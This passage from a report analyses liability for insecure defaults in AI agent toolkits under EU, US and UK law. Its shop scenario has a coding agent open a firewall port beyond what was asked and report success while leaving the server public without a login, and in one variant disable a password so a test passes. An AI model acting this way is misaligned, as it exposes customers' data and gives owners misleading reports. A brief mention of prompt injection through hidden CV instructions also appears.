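Ray's maintainers still tell deployers to keep clusters on a controlled network. This is reasonable, because the login token crosses the network unencrypted unless the deployer adds encryption. But the login that Anyscale promised in November 2023 took two years to arrive and about another year to become the default, and attackers were using open clusters for most of that time.

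### Two disputes over the MCP kits

The MCP project publishes software development kits (SDKs), libraries for building MCP servers and clients. In 2025 the Python SDK left protection against DNS rebinding off by default. Its maintainers accepted this as a vulnerability, and MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Python SDK* (2025) classes it as CWE-1188. The maintainers published the entry on 2 December 2025, the day Ray's entry in the same category was rejected. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414* covers the same fault in the TypeScript SDK.

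The MCP maintainers reported their own default through GitHub, whereas VulnCheck reported Ray's even though Anyscale said it was by design. The MCP kits broke a published rule, since the specification required servers to check where browser requests came from, while Ray's documentation had no comparable rule about login. If a vendor's security model determines what counts as a vulnerability, the vendor can avoid CVEs by promising less security.

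The maintainers took the opposite view of a second complaint. A client starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, a method called stdio. This is dangerous if an application lets strangers edit that configuration, for example through a web form without a login, because they can enter any command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports such flaws in ten products. OX Security asked Anthropic to restrict the commands that the official kits will run, which would have protected every product built on them.

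Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security, Anthropic considers stdio a secure default and expects developers to check user input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project likewise lists certain attacks through stdio among intentional behaviours. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic no longer controls the standard alone, since it donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025.

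OX Security has a point about efficiency, because fixing products one at a time was going slowly. Only three of the ten products in its list had a patch when it published. But the list also includes Upsonic, a toolkit that restricted commands. Attackers could get past the restriction because it allowed `npx`, a program that downloads and runs other programs and that many ordinary MCP servers need. A restriction in the kits would therefore have stopped some attacks and broken some legitimate servers. Anthropic's position is stronger here than Anyscale's was on the login, because starting a program is the purpose of stdio, while a cluster can run code just as well behind a password.

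### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. One maintainer can change a line that thousands of deployers would otherwise have to change, so this principle seems to make maintainers responsible, although a safer default also burdens people who were never in danger.

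Suppose a toolkit has 10,000 users, and 500 of them put it on a public server. Adding a login takes the maintainer 40 hours and each user three minutes, or 540 hours in total. If the maintainer does nothing, the 500 deployers need half an hour each to protect their servers, or 250 hours in total. So far, the deployers can prevent the harm with less total work.

But some of the 500 will forget. If an intrusion takes 20 hours to clean up, each deployer who forgets adds 19.5 hours to the total, and the login takes less total time once 15 of them (3%) forget. This assumes that the login stops every such intrusion, which is optimistic, but in the scans far more than 3% of deployers had left other toolkits open.

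Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. A deployer who doesn't know that the login is missing can't make that comparison, and the maintainer can't judge which customer records an agent should see. The test works best when applied to one setting at a time, making the maintainer responsible for the login and the deployer responsible for access to company data.

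Some repairs need work from both the toolkit's maintainers and its deployers. In October 2026 the MCP project disclosed five flaws in its TypeScript kit and released fixed versions. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), three of the fixes have no effect until deployers also change their own code or settings. Similarly, according to GitLab's advisory on the Python kit, the new protection against DNS rebinding turns on automatically only for servers built in the standard way. Developers who assembled their own have to configure it.

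### Does a warning shift responsibility?

AWS and Anyscale both warned users about the danger, and users who ignore a clear warning usually bear some of the blame. How much depends on whether the warning reached them in time. AWS added its warning after Unit 42's report, so it can't count against anyone who had deployed by then. Anyscale's warning came earlier, in Ray's documentation, but nothing in the software gave users a reason to open that page.

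A warning is also evidence against the maker, because it proves that the maker knew of the risk. AWS said the roles should never be used in production, yet a deployment command created them. The best defense is that people need a quick way to experiment, but that justifies a broad role only in a command labelled as a trial, and `agentcore launch` had no such label.

Anyscale's concern about false security has merit, since people do take more risks when they feel protected. It would justify leaving out a login if the login were useless. But a token that blocks strangers is useful, and Anyscale never produced evidence that it would have led Ray's users to open more clusters.

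### Foreseeable misuse

A maker can say that it didn't intend its product to be misused, but this defence gets weaker as the misuse becomes more common. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz tested 3,074 public servers running LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. Of these, 294 accepted the example administrator key, `sk-1234`, which gave access to the operator's paid model accounts.

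This is unusually good evidence of copying, because few people would independently pick `sk-1234`. Some of the 294 may be decoys, since Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy program imitates LiteLLM, among others. Even if half were decoys, the maintainers of any toolkit could expect a few per cent of public deployments to keep a published password.

Foreseeable misuse should count against a maker when a small change would prevent it. The usual objection to blaming makers is that almost any misuse is foreseeable, and nobody blames a knife maker for a stabbing. But a knife maker can't prevent stabbings without making the knife useless, whereas LiteLLM could refuse to start with `sk-1234`, as OpenClaw's gateway does with its published placeholders, and legitimate users would lose nothing. By this standard, Anyscale's defence was reasonable in November 2023 but poor after March 2024, when thousands of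 compromised servers had shown how people used Ray.

### What can anyone ask of volunteers?

Someone who gives software away owes its users less than a company that sells it does. An unpaid maintainer may have no time to build a login, answer reports or support old versions, and may stop publishing if the demands become too heavy.

This argument covers few of the toolkits discussed here, because Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Anthropic are not volunteers. Ray had passed 237 million downloads when it joined the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray, which already had authentication when the free version had none. The company therefore knew how to build a login, though nothing suggests that it withheld one from the free version to sell subscriptions.

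It is still fair to expect volunteers not to publish a dangerous official example, because avoiding one takes almost no work, unlike building a login system. A maintainer who doesn't have time to write a safe example can delete the unsafe one. PraisonAI's sample file would have been safer if its author had left out the line that replaced the loopback address.

### Did the deployer make a free choice?

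Microsoft advises making public access an explicit decision. A deployer who makes that decision bears much of the responsibility for the result. But deployers can only make it if they know the risk and have a workable alternative, and the cases differ in how much they knew and how workable their alternatives were.

Mage AI's official chart opened the server, so its deployers did not make that choice. Someone who exposes AutoGen Studio has chosen the public address and can see that no login page appears. Before version 2.52.0, Ray's deployers could choose the address but had no built-in login to turn on, so the alternative was to build a protected network. Saglam tells Ray's users to search cluster configurations, container images and Helm charts for the option that opens the dashboard. Deployers often get such files from someone else, and then may not have chosen the option themselves.

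A company with a security team has less excuse than a student for deploying an insecure configuration. It has the staff to review the configuration before customers' data goes in, which its customers cannot do. A bad default makes failure more likely, but it doesn't remove the company's duty to check.

### One incident with four parties

Suppose a small online shop wants an agent to answer customers' emails. Its owner rents a cloud server and asks a coding agent to install a toolkit. The toolkit's official sample file sets it to listen on 0.0.0.0 with the login off, and the warning that the file is for development only is on a separate documentation page. The coding agent copies the file. When it can't reach the server from outside, it opens the port in the cloud host's firewall. It reports that everything works, and the owner approves. Three days later a stranger asks the shop's agent for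 customers' emails and gets them.

| Party | Its part in the exposure | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Published the sample file | A login in the file |
| Supplier of the coding agent | Sold an agent that copied the file and opened the firewall | A check for public ports without a login |
| Cloud host | Supplied a public address behind a closed firewall | Asking the owner before the port opened |
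| Deployer | Approved the result | Opening the address on a phone |

The maintainer bears the most responsibility for the missing login. Adding one to the sample would have taken little work, the note about development shows that the maintainer knew of the danger, and the owner never saw that note.

The coding agent's supplier is a close second, because its agent made the server public. The supplier could also build one check that covers every toolkit its customers install, which no single maintainer can do. It can argue that the agent followed official instructions and had the owner's permission, but it can't assume that the owner would notice the problem. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, coding agents seldom mentioned the flaws they had copied unless someone asked. Microsoft had already warned that AI-written configuration could follow weak security practices.

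The cloud host has the best defence. Its firewall was closed by default, and it can't easily distinguish an open agent from an ordinary website, which is supposed to be public. Asking the owner about each new port would help in this case but would annoy customers who open ports every day.

The owner was the only one who knew that the agent could read customers' emails, and could have opened the address on a phone and seen within a minute that it had no password. The owner is therefore answerable to the customers, whatever the other three did, but has a fair complaint against the maintainer and the supplier.

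Small changes to the story would change who is responsible. If the owner had told the coding agent to remove the password because staff kept forgetting it, most of the responsibility would be the owner's. If the toolkit had generated a password and the coding agent had turned it off to get a test to pass, the maintainer would have done its part and the supplier would be the most responsible. If the cloud host had offered the toolkit as a one-click installation with the port already open, the host would be in the same position as the maintainers of Mage AI's old chart.

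## What the law requires of toolkit makers and deployers

A court's decision about the shop's leaked emails would depend on narrow facts, such as whether the toolkit's maker supplied it commercially and what kind of loss the victim suffered. The court would not start by asking who could have prevented the leak most cheaply. The European Union has the most specific rules, in two laws that take effect between September 2026 and December 2027. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general rule that software must be secure by default.

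### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, it will require much of what CISA's guidance only recommends. Manufacturers must supply their products "with a secure by default configuration", protect them from unauthorised access, for example with a login, and limit the ways an attacker can reach them. The invented quickstart from the first section would meet none of these three requirements.

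The rule on defaults has one exception, for a tailor-made product whose business customer has agreed to different defaults. A toolkit that anyone can download isn't tailor-made, so its maker can't avoid the rule with a licence clause in which every user accepts weaker settings.

Manufacturers also have some room to argue that the rule does not apply. Each assesses the risks of its own product and can treat a requirement as inapplicable if it justifies this in its technical documentation. Anyscale might have argued that Ray needs no login because it is meant to run on a trusted network. But the assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. Since the ShadowRay attacks, it would be hard to call a Ray cluster on the public internet unforeseeable.

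The Act also requires instructions that allow users to install and run the product securely and that describe any foreseeable misuse that could create a significant risk. A maker who publishes a sample file that undoes a safe default, as PraisonAI did, would probably break this rule even if the software complied. No authority has confirmed this reading yet, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

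A note that a setting is "for development only" would give the maker little legal protection. Makers may release unfinished software that doesn't comply with the law, but only for a limited testing period and with a visible sign that it doesn't comply. Langflow's ordinary releases weren't test versions, so the comment in its code about automatic login would not have qualified them for this exception.

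Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €600 million. A company with a turnover of €4 million still faces a maximum of €15 million, although authorities must take its size into account when setting the fine.

Most toolkit makers will be able to certify their own compliance, because agent toolkits aren't on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of "important" products, which includes password managers and operating systems. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, reported in mid-September that the EU had not yet published an official technical standard for them to follow. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July, but it isn't binding.

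Products on the market before 11 December 2027 must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. An update that only fixes security holes doesn't count, but new features that increase the risk usually do. A toolkit that adds features every month would therefore come under the rules quickly, but an abandoned one could keep its unsafe default.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

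A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. The Act applies only to commercial supply, but a toolkit can be commercial even if the software is free. The preamble's examples include charging more for technical support than it costs, using the software as a platform to sell other services, and requiring users' personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. Accepting donations doesn't make a project commercial if the maintainer doesn't intend to make a profit.

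The Act doesn't cover open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise. Regular releases and financial support from companies don't change this by themselves. People who contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties under the Act. ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a draft guide from a community working group, also treats individuals who don't monetise their projects as out of scope.

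The law places the "open-source software steward" between volunteers and manufacturers. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. The preamble lists certain foundations as examples, so the Linux Foundation bodies responsible for Ray and MCP may qualify. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks, but it has no duty to ensure secure defaults, and authorities can't fine it.

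This category might also help large companies, because the preamble includes some that publish open-source software "in a business context". If Microsoft earns nothing from AutoGen, it could argue that it is only the toolkit's steward. An authority might answer that Microsoft monetises AutoGen by using it to attract cloud customers. The Commission didn't say whether organisations that give only incidental support are exempt, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

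A company that builds a volunteer's toolkit into a commercial product must check the toolkit with due diligence and make the whole product comply. If it finds a vulnerability in the toolkit, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. A company that sold a customer-service agent based on PraisonAI would therefore have to turn on the login, whatever PraisonAI's own legal status.

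Most deployers have no duties under the Act. A company that runs an agent only for itself doesn't supply a product to anyone, so it isn't a manufacturer. It becomes one if it substantially modifies the toolkit and supplies the result commercially.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting in their products. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

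Manufacturers must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. These duties cover products that were on the market before the deadline. Small companies have to report too, but authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

It is uncertain whether an insecure default counts as a vulnerability under the Act, which defines one as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. MITRE referred to the vendor's own security model when it rejected Ray's second CVE, but the Act's definition does not. If attackers take over a Ray cluster that has no login, the missing login could therefore be reportable even without a valid CVE. Anyscale could reply that the weakness is in the customer's network.

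There must also be reliable evidence that someone has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Attacks on a researcher's decoy may not meet this test, because the researcher set it up to be attacked.

### When a cloud service falls outside the Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover an agent builder that people use entirely in a browser. The Act covers remote computing only as part of a product, when the product needs the remote software to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer developed that software or is responsible for it. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage security risks, but unlike the Act, it does not require products to have secure defaults.

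AgentCore shows how a cloud service could come under the Act. Its starter toolkit was a program that developers installed, which couldn't launch an agent without Amazon's service. If Amazon released a similar program after December 2027, the Act would probably cover both the program and the parts of the service it needed. Amazon would struggle to argue that the supply was non-commercial, because customers pay for the service.

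A broad role that Amazon's program generated fits the ordinary meaning of a default, although Amazon could still argue that the customer configured it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also complains that the Commission did not resolve the overlap between the Act and NIS2 for cloud components, so a provider may have to comply with both.

### Compensation for defective software

The Cyber Resilience Act is mainly about supervising what manufacturers sell. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers compensation. According to a European Parliament summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Member states must write the new rules into national law.

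An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

Software is a product under the Directive, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet, so the Directive covers a cloud-only agent builder even though the Cyber Resilience Act does not. Information isn't a product, and the preamble includes "the mere source code of software" in that exclusion, so an example script on a documentation page may not count as a product. But a court assessing the toolkit must consider its installation instructions, so a dangerous quickstart could help make the toolkit itself defective.

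A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so AWS's statement that nobody should use its generated roles in production wouldn't be a complete defence. A safer later version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the login in Langflow 1.13 wouldn't be enough to prove a claim about version 1.12.

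If a claimant shows that a toolkit broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court must presume that the toolkit was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. From December 2027, an unsafe default that violates the Cyber Resilience Act could trigger this presumption.

A criminal's role in the attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's can if the victim was also at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update. A manufacturer also can't use a licence to exclude its liability to the injured person, so the "as is" clause in the MIT licence would not defeat a valid claim.

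The Directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain types of damage.

| What happens after an intruder takes over an agent | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A machine that the agent controls injures someone | Yes |
| The agent deletes someone's family photos, with no backup | Yes |
| The agent deletes a company's customer database | No, the data is professional |
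| The deployer receives a large bill for model use | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The agent leaks customers' emails | No, though data protection law may help |

Most of the harm in the cases above falls in the last three rows of the table. Attackers stole keys, used up computing time and got into companies' systems. A person who runs OpenClaw on a home computer is more likely to have a claim than a company that runs Langflow on a server.

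Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the software, and the software's original developer or supplier is not. The manufacturer is also liable for defects in commercial components it integrates, but the injured person can claim from the component's maker too.

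A deployer can be liable as well, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A company that writes an agent with LangChain and puts it into service might therefore be its manufacturer. It is unclear how much development this takes, and adding two keys to a ready-made file involves very little.

### Data protection and the AI Act

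For the shop's customers, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would be more useful than either law. The owner is the "controller" because they decide why and how the shop uses customers' data. A controller must protect personal data with appropriate security and usually has to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours. Customers can claim compensation for the harm a violation causes them, including distress.

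Under the GDPR, a toolkit maker that never handles customers' data has no duty to secure it. A cloud provider that stores or processes the data for a deployer is a "processor" and has its own duty to keep it secure. The GDPR therefore makes most deployers responsible for checking defaults that someone else chose.

The EU's AI Act adds duties mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The recruiter's CV-scoring system from the first section would probably be one, while an agent that sorts bug reports would not. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Hiding instructions in a CV is arguably such an attempt. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product shown to meet that Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

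The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A supplier that publishes a tool under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement, but under the preamble, the open-source exceptions do not cover components monetised, for example, through paid support. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

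Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Makers should check the current text before relying on either date.

### Licences and negligence in the United States

A deployer in the United States who loses money through an unsafe default would first have to overcome the disclaimer in the toolkit's licence. American courts often enforce such terms, especially between businesses, if the wording is conspicuous enough. But a disclaimer generally binds only those who accepted it, and the shop's customers never saw the licence.

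Those customers could sue the maker for negligence. They would have to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused their loss. The maker might argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, but the more foreseeable the attack was, the weaker that argument is.

The economic-loss rule is a larger obstacle. In many states it bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Surprise bills for model use and the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion are both losses of this kind.

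States apply the rule differently. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a hospital group's employees to sue it after criminals stole their personal data. It held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on an internet-accessible system must take reasonable care to protect it. This reasoning applies more easily to a deployer than to a toolkit maker, who collects no data from the victims.

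Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity was about whether Perplexity's browser agent had permission to shop on Amazon's site, so it offers little help on who should be liable for an insecure default.

### The router cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC has used this power against insecure defaults in home routers.

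The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2016 case against ASUS is the closest precedent for an insecure quickstart. ASUS routers let people plug in a storage drive and reach their files over the internet. According to the FTC, the set-up wizard's default option let anyone on the internet open the drive without a login, and the wizard didn't explain this. Attackers got into the drives of more than 12,900 people. ASUS settled and agreed to run a security programme, with independent audits for 20 years.

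The FTC sued D-Link in 2017 over security flaws in its routers and cameras, including a fixed username and password that were both "guest". D-Link had advertised its products as "easy to secure". A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone who had been harmed, but gave it permission to amend the claim. Some of the deception claims survived. D-Link settled in 2019 without admitting liability and agreed to a security programme with outside assessments for ten years.

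Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided that an insecure default is unlawful in itself. The D-Link ruling suggests that the FTC would have a stronger case against a toolkit whose users had demonstrably been attacked, such as Mage AI's old chart, than against one that only had a worrying setting. A toolkit maker could also argue that its users are developers, who can avoid the harm by reading the documentation. That argument would be more convincing for Ray, whose documentation disclosed the missing login, than for Langflow, whose documentation once described a setting incorrectly.

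A maker that advertises its toolkit as secure takes on additional legal risk, because the FTC can treat a false security claim as deception. The drawback is that this gives makers an incentive to promise nothing about security.

### The British ban on default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network. Each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. California has had a similar rule since 2020.

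The British ban covers devices and the software that comes with them or that they need to work. It doesn't cover a toolkit that someone downloads to a laptop or a rented server, so it didn't apply to Langflow's built-in password. Selling a home assistant with Langflow already installed and the same password on every unit would probably have broken the law.

The ban also does not require a product to have a password, so an agent server with no login, like PraisonAI's, would not violate this rule even on a device that it covers.

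### The same unsafe default from three makers

Suppose three makers each release a new agent toolkit in January 2028, and all three toolkits give every agent a public address without a login. A volunteer publishes the first under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. A company gives the second away under the same licence and sells support at a profit. The third is a cloud provider's paid service, which customers use entirely in a browser. All three makers offer their toolkits in the EU and the United States.

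| Law | Unpaid volunteer | Company selling support | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exempt | Probably in breach | Outside the Act |
| Product liability directive | Exempt | Unclear | Covered |
| GDPR | No duty without handling the data | No duty without handling the data | Own duty to secure the data |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Action very unlikely | Action possible | Action possible |

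A volunteer who maintains a toolkit can lawfully leave an insecure default in place. A company that builds the toolkit into a commercial product would have to correct the default, but a business that installs the toolkit for its own use isn't protected by that requirement. If an intruder copies the business's customer data, the business is responsible for the breach under the GDPR and can't pass the claim on to the volunteer.

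The support company has the strongest reason to change the default, because it could face a fine before anyone has been harmed. Its best defence would be that the free download and the paid support are separate businesses. This is difficult to argue, but not impossible, because the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act lists profitable support as a possible sign of commercial supply.

The company's liability for compensation is less certain. The product liability directive's preamble mentions software supplied for a price or for personal data, but not support. It also says a free product can have a commercial character. A court could reasonably decide either way, so the company might pay a fine for the default and still owe nothing to a user whose photos an intruder deleted.

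No authority can fine the cloud provider under the Cyber Resilience Act for the unsafe default, but the provider would probably have to compensate the user for the photos. The Act could apply to the provider, however, if it published a small program that customers install to manage their agents and the program needed the cloud service to work.

None of this helps a business if an intruder wipes its own database. The business has no claim under the product liability directive against any of the three makers, because the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. Any claim against the cloud provider would depend mainly on their contract, which probably limits the provider's liability. If the business used the volunteer's toolkit, its only agreement with the volunteer is the open-source licence, which disclaims all liability.
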